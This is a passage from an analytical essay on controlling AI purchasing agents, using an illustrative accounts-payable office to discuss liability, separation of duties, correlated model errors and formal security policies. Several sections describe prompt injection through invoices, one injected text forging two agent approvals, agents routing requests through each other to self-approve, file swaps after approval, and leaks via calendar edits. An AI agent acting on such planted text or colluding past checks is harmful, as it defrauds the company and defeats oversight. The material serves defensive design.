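Missing logs lower p, and so does doubt about who was responsible. A developer may blame the company for giving its agent too much access, while the company blames the model. For a penalty to follow, somebody has to notice the incident while the evidence exists, trace it to the right company and prove that company's fault. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Then

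p = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39

Each step is more likely than not to succeed, yet p is below the 0.5 that would make the company buy the email filter.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models a similar problem, in which sellers in an online marketplace lose reputation when customers complain. A perfectly calculating dishonest seller could still do harm of 0.023 on the paper's scale. The harm rose to 0.088 when the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%, and to 0.125 when false complaints became four times as common. False complaints increase the harm because they make it harder to tell a guilty seller from an innocent one.

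In the Medicare case, the developer discovered the access, so the chance of a penalty depended partly on a company that might have to pay it. Mallah notes that organizations have systematic incentives not to disclose incidents, and calls for mandatory reporting. If a regulator fines a company $100,000 for an incident it reports and $400,000 for one it hides (illustrative figures), reporting is cheaper only if the company thinks it has more than a 25% chance of exposure. Doubling the fine for companies that report would raise that threshold to 50%, so harsher punishment could lead companies to report fewer incidents.

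### Insurance and bonds

Insurance makes sure that victims get paid, but it can weaken deterrence. Suppose the company in the filter example buys a policy that covers everything above the first $50,000 of a penalty, and that the law allows this. With p at 0.9, the filter now saves the company only 0.15 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $6,750 a year, so the company has little reason to spend $30,000 on it.

The insurer has a better reason to want the filter, which saves it 0.15 × 0.9 × $350,000 = $47,250 a year in expected claims. It could take $30,000 off the premium of any customer that installed one and still save money. The company would then buy the filter after all. This works only if the insurer can check that the filter is running and can estimate how much it helps, which is difficult without years of claims data.

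Agents create a further problem for insurers because many run on the same few models, and Mallah warns that agents with a shared model can all fail together. Car crashes are usually independent of one another, but if an insurer covers a thousand offices and a new attack works on the model they all use, the claims could arrive in the same week.

A bond deals with owners who can't pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem", in which someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause has too little reason to take care. If the company has only $100,000, it can pay only that much of a $400,000 penalty, and the filter saves it just $13,500 a year even with p at 0.9. A regulator could require the company to deposit $400,000 before it runs the agent, and take the money if the agent causes harm, so that the company again risks losing the full penalty.

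But at 6% interest, tying up $400,000 costs $24,000 a year, which a large company would hardly notice and a small one might not be able to afford. A bond also doesn't make detection more likely. Holding the money in an account in AP-2's name wouldn't help either, because only the company would care about losing it.

### Acts that the owner didn't foresee

If Helen had no reason to expect AP-3 to offer the paper merchant a surcharge, the company had no reason to forbid it. A bigger fine wouldn't have changed that, because a company can't take a precaution it hasn't thought of. Where the owner's liability depends on negligence, a court may also decide that no reasonable company would have foreseen the offer, and impose no penalty.

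Strict liability, which makes the owner pay whether or not it was careless, still has some effect here because it gives the company a reason to ask whether AP-3 should be able to email suppliers without a person's approval. Requiring approval would reduce the risk of surcharges, leaked files and problems nobody has imagined yet. But careful owners pay along with careless ones, and some firms may give up agents that would have done more good than harm. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

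Owners can often foresee more of their agents' behaviour than they admit. In Okamoto and colleagues' main comparison, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions predicted which models would do well. A company could discover most of the behaviour that might later surprise it by running its own purchasing cases 25 times each, as the researchers did, before giving the agent any money to spend. A court could reasonably expect such tests, even from a company that relied on the developer's description and was honestly surprised. The tests would still miss behaviour that appears only when nothing in the text suggests a test, and a penalty can at most make the owner limit the agent's permissions in response to that risk.

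## Whether separation of duties holds between agents

An owner can also limit its agents by splitting a sensitive job between them. In the accounts-payable office, AP-1 matches invoices and AP-2 releases payments. The 2001 definition of static separation of duties covers this without any change. The company adopts the constraint ({Agent matching, Agent payment}, 2), and the lists of who holds each role have no name in common:

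{AP-1} ∩ {AP-2} = ∅

An auditor who checked the role tables would find nothing wrong. Designers have also carried over stricter rules. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, requires a version's author and approver to be different. The server enforces this, so a faulty app can't get around it. *SARC* (2026) describes a purchase that needs the combined authority of the requester, the manager and the finance department.

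These rules compare identifiers, so the company could satisfy them by running the same model under both names. Ruth and Marta, by contrast, had separate minds and interests, and Marta had a reason to report Ruth because she could lose her job by keeping quiet.

AP-2 has no job to lose, so the last two protections mostly disappear. Researchers can measure whether two agents at least make separate mistakes.

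Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that having one agent act and another review the action protects less than dividing those roles between two people. They expect agents with similar training data to share blind spots and fall for the same hostile inputs. They think requiring several parties to authorize an action works only if the reviewers know different things and make fairly unrelated errors. They prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification, which means a mathematical proof that a system can't break a given rule.

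They argue this without measuring it, and some of them work for firms that sell AI security services. The size of the problem depends on how often two checkers miss the same thing.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose AP-1 and AP-2 each miss a bad payment with probability q = 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability q² = 0.01. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

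P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has variance q(1 − q), and the covariance of the two results is P(both miss) − q². Correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

With ρ = 0.6, an illustrative value, the probability that both agents miss a bad invoice is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. AP-2 therefore misses 64% of the bad invoices that AP-1 misses, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Of 200 bad invoices a year (also illustrative), 20 get past one checker, 2 past two independent checkers, and about 13 past this pair. At ρ = 1, AP-2 catches nothing that AP-1 misses.

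Ruth and Marta aren't fully independent either, since they work in the same office and learned the same procedures. With ρ = 0.2, they would both miss the same 2.8% of bad payments.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

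That 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't ρ, which depends on how often they are wrong together. Several newer works measure this more directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

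k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used much newer models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar figure for a pair, about 7.4 times with q = 0.08.

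*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested forecasts. For each correlation, the last column of the table shows the share of bad payments that two checkers would both miss if each missed 10%.

| Task | Models compared | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | The same small model, asked twice | 0.91 | 9.2% |
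| Numerical estimates | Different small models | 0.59 | 6.3% |
| Forecasts of events after training | Pairs of Claude models | 0.75 | 7.8% |
| Forecasts of events after training | Claude with Qwen | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Choosing the better answer | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Choosing the better answer | A leading model with a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Nine models, seven families | 0.39 | 4.5% |

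The conversion is rough, because an estimate or a forecast can be wrong by degrees, while a payment check gives only a yes or no. None of these tasks involved invoices. Still, the illustrative 0.6 is close to what Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models. A second copy of the same model seems to be of almost no use as a checker.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors, though the comparison is loose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typically reported for human forecasters in earlier work on other questions. Kohli estimated that ten people supply the equivalent of four to six independent votes, but that test treated the majority view of human annotators as the right answer, which may overstate people's independence.

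A reviewer can also overrate work that resembles its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across all nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after adjustment for accuracy. The study also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so upgrading both AP-1 and AP-2 could lower q and raise ρ.

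### Training, input and coordination

Two agents can approve the same bad payment for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Shared training is the usual explanation for the figures in the table, since developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, but none of these studies has isolated its effect. *Shared Item-Level Error* points out that awkward questions and mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to err together. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main test, so shared training could account for much of the rest. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models with a common reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, so sharing a training method does not always make errors more correlated.

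Shared input is a separate problem. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) notes that two agents can run on the same model and still read different material. AP-1 and AP-2 could also come from rival companies and read the same invoice, in which case instructions hidden in it may redirect both. The figures in the table come from ordinary questions with no attacker, so they don't indicate how often that would happen. The rate could be higher than those figures, because an attacker can tailor the text to the agents.

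*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. If payment needs signatures from two of three parties, one compromised signer can't produce a valid approval, but two can. The protection against a single compromised signer assumes that the signers hold separate credentials and that honest ones don't sign unsupported false claims. If the signers are agents, a single injected text could produce both signatures, so an attacker might need to succeed only once even though the rule appears to require two successes.

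The second agent may also have only the first agent's statement to examine. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an authenticated message with delegated authority raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the underlying claim was false. The increase was about as large when the claim was true, and the model had no way to tell the two cases apart. If AP-2 sees only "AP-1 has matched this invoice", its signature adds no check on the invoice. *MasDrift* (2026) states as a principle that agreement between agents doesn't amount to authorization by the user.

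*Coordination* means that the agents work together to get the payment through. Two agents with the same instruction to clear the week's invoices might do this without conspiring, if each treats the other's approval as one more step to complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) repeats a warning from an industry analysis that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Clark and Wilson's remedy of assigning people to steps at random helps little if the company is choosing among twenty copies of one model.

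A correlation measured on ordinary questions can't show whether agents will coordinate. Two agents might have ρ = 0.1 on an exam and still approve the same bad payment every time if they are cooperating to get it through.

### Different models

Buying AP-1 and AP-2 from different companies seems to make their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, error correlations were only 0.047 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues likewise found little difference between same-provider and different-provider pairs.

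Pairing models of different strength lowered the correlation much more, to the 0.07 in the table. But the small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the six leading models in the same test. For checkers with error rates q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁) · q₂(1 − q₂))

Two of the leading models, whose average correlation was 0.44, would both err on about 5.5% of items, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. The weaker checker's mistakes therefore offset nearly all the benefit of independence. If AP-2 ran on the small model, had a veto, and erred at the same rate on good invoices, it would also hold up about a third of the company's legitimate payments.

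Choosing the models carefully can improve on this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only about two independent votes by the measure Kohli used. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, removing strong models that duplicated each other's errors. The new panels were more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

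The company can't read ρ off a supplier's label, but it can estimate it. Suppose it plants 200 bad invoices in a test, and each agent misses 20 of them. If 12 of those are the same invoices, the agents both miss 6%, and

ρ = (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.56

Twelve shared misses give only a rough estimate (all these figures are illustrative), but it is better than assuming that two differently branded models judge independently. The test would need to include invoices with hidden instructions, since the company can't infer from honest mistakes how often both models would fail together under attack.

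### Different information

The company could also give the two agents different information. AP-1 would read the invoice. AP-2 would see only the purchase order, the delivery record, and an amount and account number in fixed fields, so a sentence hidden in the invoice could not reach it. Even two copies of one model might then catch different problems.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, includes patterns of this kind. One gives untrusted material to a quarantined reader. In another, one agent fetches and builds a program but can't run it, while a second can run it but can't change it. The patterns are optional, and the case for them rests on design reasoning rather than measured miss rates. Michael and Roesner add that systems which separate privileges between models struggle to stay flexible while they run. For example, AP-2 can't open an odd invoice to check it.

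Restricting what AP-2 reads also doesn't protect it from a wrong value in a permitted field. If the account number field contains the fraudster's account number, AP-2 needs another record to compare it with.

### A person as the second party

As a human reviewer, Marta restores the three protections that two agents lack. She doesn't share the agents' training, she could lose her job, and she can report what she finds. Gekker and colleagues count human review among the more independent safeguards.

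Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands suggests that a person's misses are nearly independent of a model's. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 got past both the testers and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, far lower than between leading models.

The second check still added almost nothing because the testers approved most of the commands. An independent second party helps only if it examines what it approves, so a person is better suited to checking a few payments than a stream of approval requests.

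### A fixed check

The last remedy gives the second decision to ordinary code instead of a model or a person. Under *three-way matching*, a common accounting control, the company pays only if the invoice matches the purchase order and the record of what arrived. If the paper merchant bills $8,400 for 120 boxes at $70 each, but the order says 120 boxes and the warehouse recorded 100, the code compares the three quantities and blocks the payment. It doesn't interpret prose, so hidden text can't change its decision, and it doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

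None of the works discussed here tested three-way matching between agents, but two tested other fixed checks. Zhu and colleagues gave agents approvals with invalid proofs. Two of the four models asked to go ahead anyway in more than half of the trials. The check blocked all of these requests by design, since all it does is reject invalid proofs. In another test, two compromised signers supported a false claim with valid signatures, and every such action went through because the check could verify who had signed but not whether the claim was true.

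Jing built a fuller system, in which one part drafts an action, a fixed gate decides whether to allow it, another part carries it out and an auditor reviews the record. In a test of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded without the system and 7.7% succeeded with it. The system includes a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer; without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. This is one researcher's test of his own design, and it does not cover coordination between agents.

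Jing found that, in an early version, an attacker could get approval for a file and then swap the file before it ran. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents and allowing it to be used only once. AP-2's approval should likewise cover one payment of a stated amount to a stated account, and expire once the payment is sent.

With a fixed check, independence depends on who creates the records rather than who checks them. If AP-1 can create purchase orders and delivery records as well as match invoices, three-way matching compares the agent's work with itself. Clark and Wilson had a different person enter each record for this reason. The company could have the purchasing manager create orders and warehouse staff scan deliveries, and give AP-1 read-only access to both. A false invoice would then pass only if the manager and the warehouse staff, who have no reason to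 help, both entered false records.

This works for paper, which arrives in boxes that someone can count. A cleaning company's invoice has no matching delivery to scan, so the third record exists only if someone in the building confirms that the cleaners came.

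## How much purpose and judgement a policy can express

Even when someone confirms that the cleaners came, the records don't show whether the office needed them that week. Suppose Marta gives AP-2 a standing instruction to "pay only genuine invoices for goods we needed". Imran would understand it at once. A machine-checkable policy is a rule that a program can evaluate from the data it has at the time, without a person or a model interpreting it. To turn Marta's instruction into one, the company has to write tests for "genuine" and "needed".

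The word "needed" is hard to express in a policy because nobody can say in advance what will count as needed. Two well-known mathematical results also limit security policies, but they do not explain this problem. One concerns the rules that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run, and the other concerns whether an algorithm can work out who might eventually get a permission. A company can deal with those limits by buying a better monitor or simplifying its permissions, but neither step would settle what counts as needed.

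### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied guards that monitor a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a guard's decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider showed that a guard of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

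- The rule judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. The program might stop at any moment, so the guard can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will put it right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions *safety properties*. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule, then P is a safety property when

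¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′

The rule "AP-2 never pays a supplier who isn't on the approved list" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. The $20,000 daily limit is also a safety property, since a guard can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over the limit.

The rule "AP-2 eventually pays every genuine invoice" is not a safety property, because however long the paper merchant has waited, AP-2 might still pay tomorrow. If the company adds a 30-day deadline, an invoice left unpaid after 30 days definitely violates the rule, but the guard still can't enforce it, because halting AP-2 doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider makes the same point about rules that require users to get access within a certain number of seconds.

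Rules against leaking information fail the first condition. Suppose the company wants AP-3's emails to reveal nothing about suppliers' bank details. To detect a leak, the guard would have to determine whether AP-3 would have written a different email if the account number had been different, and a single run can't show that. The guard can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a supplier's record". This prevents the leak, but it also stops AP-3 from looking up the paper merchant's record and then replying to the merchant's complaint.

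Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They required that a monitor's output always obey the rule and that the monitor not alter a run that already obeys it.

Suppose every payment run must include a reconciliation entry, which compares the total paid with the total of the invoices. A guard that can only halt AP-2 would have to stop it before the first payment, since AP-2 might never write the entry. An editing monitor can queue the payments, report to AP-2 that they have gone through, and release them all once AP-2 writes the entry. If AP-2 never writes it, the payments stay in the queue. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction happens completely or not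 at all.

Ligatti and his co-authors proved that editing monitors can enforce *renewal properties*, provided that a program can check the rule on any finite run and that doing nothing counts as obeying it. Under a renewal property, an endless run obeys the rule exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the run so far obeys it. A long series of complete payment runs qualifies, since the books are in order at the end of each. The rule "AP-2 eventually closes every supplier query that it opens" is not a renewal property. If AP-2 always opens a new query before it closes the last one, some query is always open, even though AP-2 eventually closes each one.

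The monitor can't hold back an action if the program needs a response from the outside world before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor has to send the email to get a reply, and can't take the email back if the program then misuses the reply. In the office, if AP-2 needs the bank's confirmation before it can write the reconciliation entry, the queue won't work.

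Marta's instruction, "Never pay for goods that we didn't need", is a safety property, because such a payment is a definite violation. Even the simplest guard could enforce it if it could tell which goods the company needed.

### What an algorithm can work out about permissions

In access control, "safety" also refers to whether a principal could ever obtain a right it shouldn't have, such as AP-1 getting permission to release payments. The role tables show that AP-1 doesn't have that permission today, but administrators change the tables, and the company wants to know whether future changes could grant it.

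*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

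They proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether a right could leak. The commands are simple, but they can create new subjects without limit, so a system can use the growing table as memory and simulate any computer program. Predicting whether a right will ever leak can then be as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

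A company may still be able to determine whether its own system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, yet people have proved that particular grammars are unambiguous. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they admitted that such systems weren't very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about how hard this restricted case is. They left the general result unchanged but questioned whether its definition of safety was meaningful.

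RBAC systems are easier to analyse if the company restricts what can change. Suppose it fixes the roles and their permissions, and lets administrators change only who holds which role. With three employees and three roles, UA has nine possible employee-role pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible versions of the table, which a program can check in an instant.

Large organizations need a better method than checking every possible table one by one. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* cites a case study at Dresdner Bank, where the system had around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. That makes 52 million possible user-role pairs, so the number of possible tables is finite but has more than 15 million digits, and no computer could go through them all.

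Li, who later co-wrote Perplexity's response to NIST, and Tripunitara start from the present tables and the rules by which partly trusted administrators may change them. They can then ask:

- Could Ruth ever get the Release payment role?
- Will Marta always have it?
- Could anyone ever hold both Register supplier and Release payment?

For two broad classes of RBAC system, they found efficient ways to answer questions like these. Comparing two groups that both change can be much harder, for example when checking that everyone who can release payments will always be an employee. Jha, Li and colleagues showed that the analysis is PSPACE-complete for RBAC in general, which means that every known method could take an impractically long time in the worst case. They also identified two restricted versions of the problem that a program can solve efficiently.

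Li and Tripunitara's analysis leaves out trusted users, such as the system security officer, who could break the requirements but whom the organization trusts not to. If the company lets an agent assign roles and counts it as trusted, a finding that the system is safe will assume that the agent never makes a bad assignment. It would be wiser to treat the agent as untrusted and analyze what its role assignments could lead to.

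Agents that start sub-agents as they work keep creating new subjects, which is the feature that made the 1976 problem so hard. Attenuation avoids this difficulty because a chain of agents that starts without the "release payment" permission never acquires it, so nobody has to trace the chain to check.

Checking one invoice against a finite set of records is an easy computation once somebody has defined what to compute, so undecidability doesn't explain the trouble with "needed" either.

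### What nobody can state in advance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules. He said it arises both because the people who make a rule can't foresee every case and because they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

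"Needed" has clear cases too. The company needed printer paper and didn't need a third coffee machine. Spare parts for a breakdown that never happened, or two years' worth of paper at half price, are less clear. Marta may have no opinion about them until the invoice arrives, so she can't yet write one into a policy. Hart thought it would be a mistake to try to settle every such case beforehand, because people would be deciding about situations they didn't yet understand.

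Agent designers have a similar problem with workflows. Li and colleagues discuss systems that stop untrusted text from changing an agent's sequence of actions. Somebody must first define the legitimate sequences, which they consider an open challenge when users can make new and complicated requests.

Two theories have nevertheless made parts of purpose and context precise enough for a program to check.

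In her theory of *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting. In 2006 Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed this idea in formal logic. Their rules specify who sends a message, who receives it, whom it concerns and what kind of information it contains, and can also refer to earlier events and later duties. The researchers used the logic to express parts of US privacy laws on health, finance and children's data.

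In the office, such a rule could allow a payables clerk to send a supplier's bank details to the company's bank if the supplier had confirmed them. RBAC can record that AP-3 may read the details and send email, but not that it may email those details only to the bank. The company still has to choose the norms and supply the facts that the logic uses, such as whether the supplier confirmed its account. The logic also doesn't show why AP-3 sent the message.

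Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing proposed in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action is for a purpose if the actor does it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. To check this, an auditor models the available actions, their likely results and how well each result serves the purpose. The auditor then works out the best plans and compares them with the log. If none of the best plans includes what the actor did, the actor wasn't pursuing only that purpose.

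Suppose AP-3 may open bank records only to pay invoices, and has one invoice to pay, from the printer. Using illustrative scores, a correct payment earns 10 points and opening a record deducts 1. AP-3 can't pay without the printer's record.

| Logged actions | Score for paying the invoice | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open the printer's record, pay | 9 | Consistent with the purpose |
| Open the printer's and the caterer's records, pay | 8 | Inconsistent, because a better plan exists |

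The method flags AP-3's access to the caterer's record as a violation. It can't rule out that AP-3 misused the printer's record, because the log would be the same if AP-3 had also wanted the account number for a fraud. It can therefore expose some violations but never prove that the actor had the right purpose. The comparison also assumes that the actor plans well. An agent that opened the caterer's record by mistake would look the same as one that was snooping, and agents make such mistakes often enough for this to be a serious drawback.

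Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan may require a permission that the task itself does not. Suppose AP-3 can compare invoices on the company's own computers or send them to an outside analysis service. If it proposes only the outside service, permission to send the invoices out will seem necessary. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for an adequate plan that stays within its existing permissions.

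### The invoice instruction, part by part

The company can now write tests for as much of Marta's instruction as its records allow. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| What Marta wants | Test that a program can run | How far the test goes |
|---|---|---|
| A known supplier | The supplier is on the approved list | All the way |
| Goods that the company ordered and received | The invoice agrees with the purchase order and the delivery record | All the way, if the records are true |
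| A fair amount | The invoice is at most 2% above the order | All the way |
| No splitting to avoid a limit | Invoices from one supplier within seven days total no more than $5,000 | Part of the way |
| Goods that the company needed | None, from these records | Nowhere |

The tolerance is an example of a vague idea that the company can replace with a number. At 2%, it allows an invoice of up to $8,568 for a paper order of $8,400. Even someone who thinks 3% would have been fairer can agree on whether an invoice passed.

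It is harder to write a rule against splitting a purchase to stay under a payment limit. Suppose AP-2 may pay at most $5,000 at a time, and a supplier bills $8,400 as two invoices of $4,200. Each is within the limit, but the seven-day total is too high, so the guard holds the second one for Marta. A supplier who waits eight days to send the second invoice avoids this check, while a courier with three genuine invoices for $2,000 each in one week is delayed. A longer window would catch more splitting but also delay more honest suppliers. The reason for the second invoice determines whether it is part of a split purchase or a separate one, and a program can check only the pattern of invoices.

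AP-2 might also split a payment itself, without meaning to deceive anyone. Zhou and Zhang note that when a request times out, an agent may plan again, change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. A payment system that detects repeated requests by an identifier wouldn't recognize these as repeats. An agent whose $8,400 payment failed might make two payments of $4,200, so the guard has to check the payment history as well as each request.

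Whether goods are "needed" is hard to check because information is missing. A purchase order shows only that somebody ordered the goods. Stock levels offer some clues. If the office uses ten boxes of paper a month, 120 boxes will last a year. But the sales team may be planning a large mailing that nobody has entered in any system.

Let x be everything in the records when AP-2 decides, and let f(x) be the policy's answer, either pay or refuse. Suppose two purchases have the same x, but the company needed only one of them. The policy gives the same answer to both, however complicated f is, so it must be wrong about one. A model used as a judge has the same problem if it reads the same records, although it may make better use of the information in them.

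The company can add information by asking the manager who wants the goods to confirm that they are needed. A program can check that the confirmation exists and came from the right person. The policy then becomes "pay for goods that the responsible manager says we needed", which isn't what Marta wrote, but it leaves the judgement to somebody who knows about the mailing and can answer for the decision. Saltzer and Schroeder's prescripts and the written reasons for break-the-glass access work similarly.

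### Context without authority

The manager's confirmation is useful only if AP-2 can't accept it from any other source. An invoice might carry the note "urgently needed, approved by Helen". AP-2 may have good reason to read the invoice, but the supplier has no authority to approve its own bill.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose within its permissions and information that would extend them. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, so the agent can send it to her. If a document contains an instruction to copy the report to Bob, the agent can't follow it, because that would require a new permission and a document can't grant one. In the office, AP-2 can use the delivery record to work out which of two open orders an invoice belongs to, but not to add a supplier to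 the approved list.

Restricting the form of the answer doesn't help much. Zhou and Zhang imagine a source that may reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. One word leaves little room for hidden instructions, but it can still send confidential data out of the company, so the guard has to check whether the source is entitled to answer that question.

This becomes harder when agents summarize for each other. If AP-3 tells AP-2 that "the goods arrived and the purchase was approved", it has combined a fact from the warehouse with a decision by some unnamed person. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim to the original evidence. AP-2's guard could then check that the approval came from the manager, and that it covered this order and not last month's.

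### What present systems depend on

Even the parts of the instruction that a program can check depend on the software around the policy. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for a policy to keep its meaning when a company puts it into practice:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything that those credentials and checks let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything that the policy permits. The condition is that the agent must not be able to do anything that the policy forbids. A program can verify this if the policy and the tool descriptions use a simple enough formal language, α accounts for every effect, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. Companies can fail to meet the condition in at least three ways.

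*Inaccurate predicates.* A predicate is a test such as "this action sends a message". Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the test covers every way to send one, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In Anthropic's example, an agent passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation, which a test could easily miss. A test can also become inaccurate when a tool changes. If a tool begins to forward data to an outside service but its name and inputs stay the same, a policy written for the old version will allow the new disclosure. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that would list what each tool can read, send and change. Somebody would have to review these contracts at each update.

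Formal rules can misstate the sentence they were translated from, and language models increasingly do the translating. Zhou and Zhang's survey gives no error rates for this work, but Adarsh Vatsa and colleagues measured some in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025). They gave models a specification of what a cloud system should allow and checked whether the resulting policy was equivalent to it. Non-reasoning models succeeded 45.8% of the time and reasoning models 93.7%. Some policies were in the correct format but had the wrong permissions.

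At the better rate, a company that had a model write 200 task policies could expect about 13 to be wrong. Newer models may do better, but the task was easier than Marta's because the models had a definite specification to match, whereas "goods we needed" has no agreed translation. Model-written rules can also be too strict, as Progent's seem to have been on open-ended tasks. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user the limits the system has derived and keeping a record of the version the user approves. Marta could then notice that the policy contained a supplier and an amount but nothing about need.

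*Incomplete mediation.* The guard has to check every action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system in which no tool will act without a signed permit for that exact action. In its tests, the tools refused all 10,000 attempts to call them directly. But it reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, on a measure that counts actions executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the tests. If an agent taking 1,800 actions an hour had that gap, about one action an hour would escape the guard, so a buyer would want a better explanation.

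Fatmi deliberately leaves out whether an agent's intention is correct and what its request means, because he argues that judging these would undermine the guarantee that the same request always gets the same answer. That is a reasonable choice for a guard, but even a perfect record from Faramesh would show only that AP-2 had permission to pay for the paper, not whether the office needed it.

### How much of the harm a program can check

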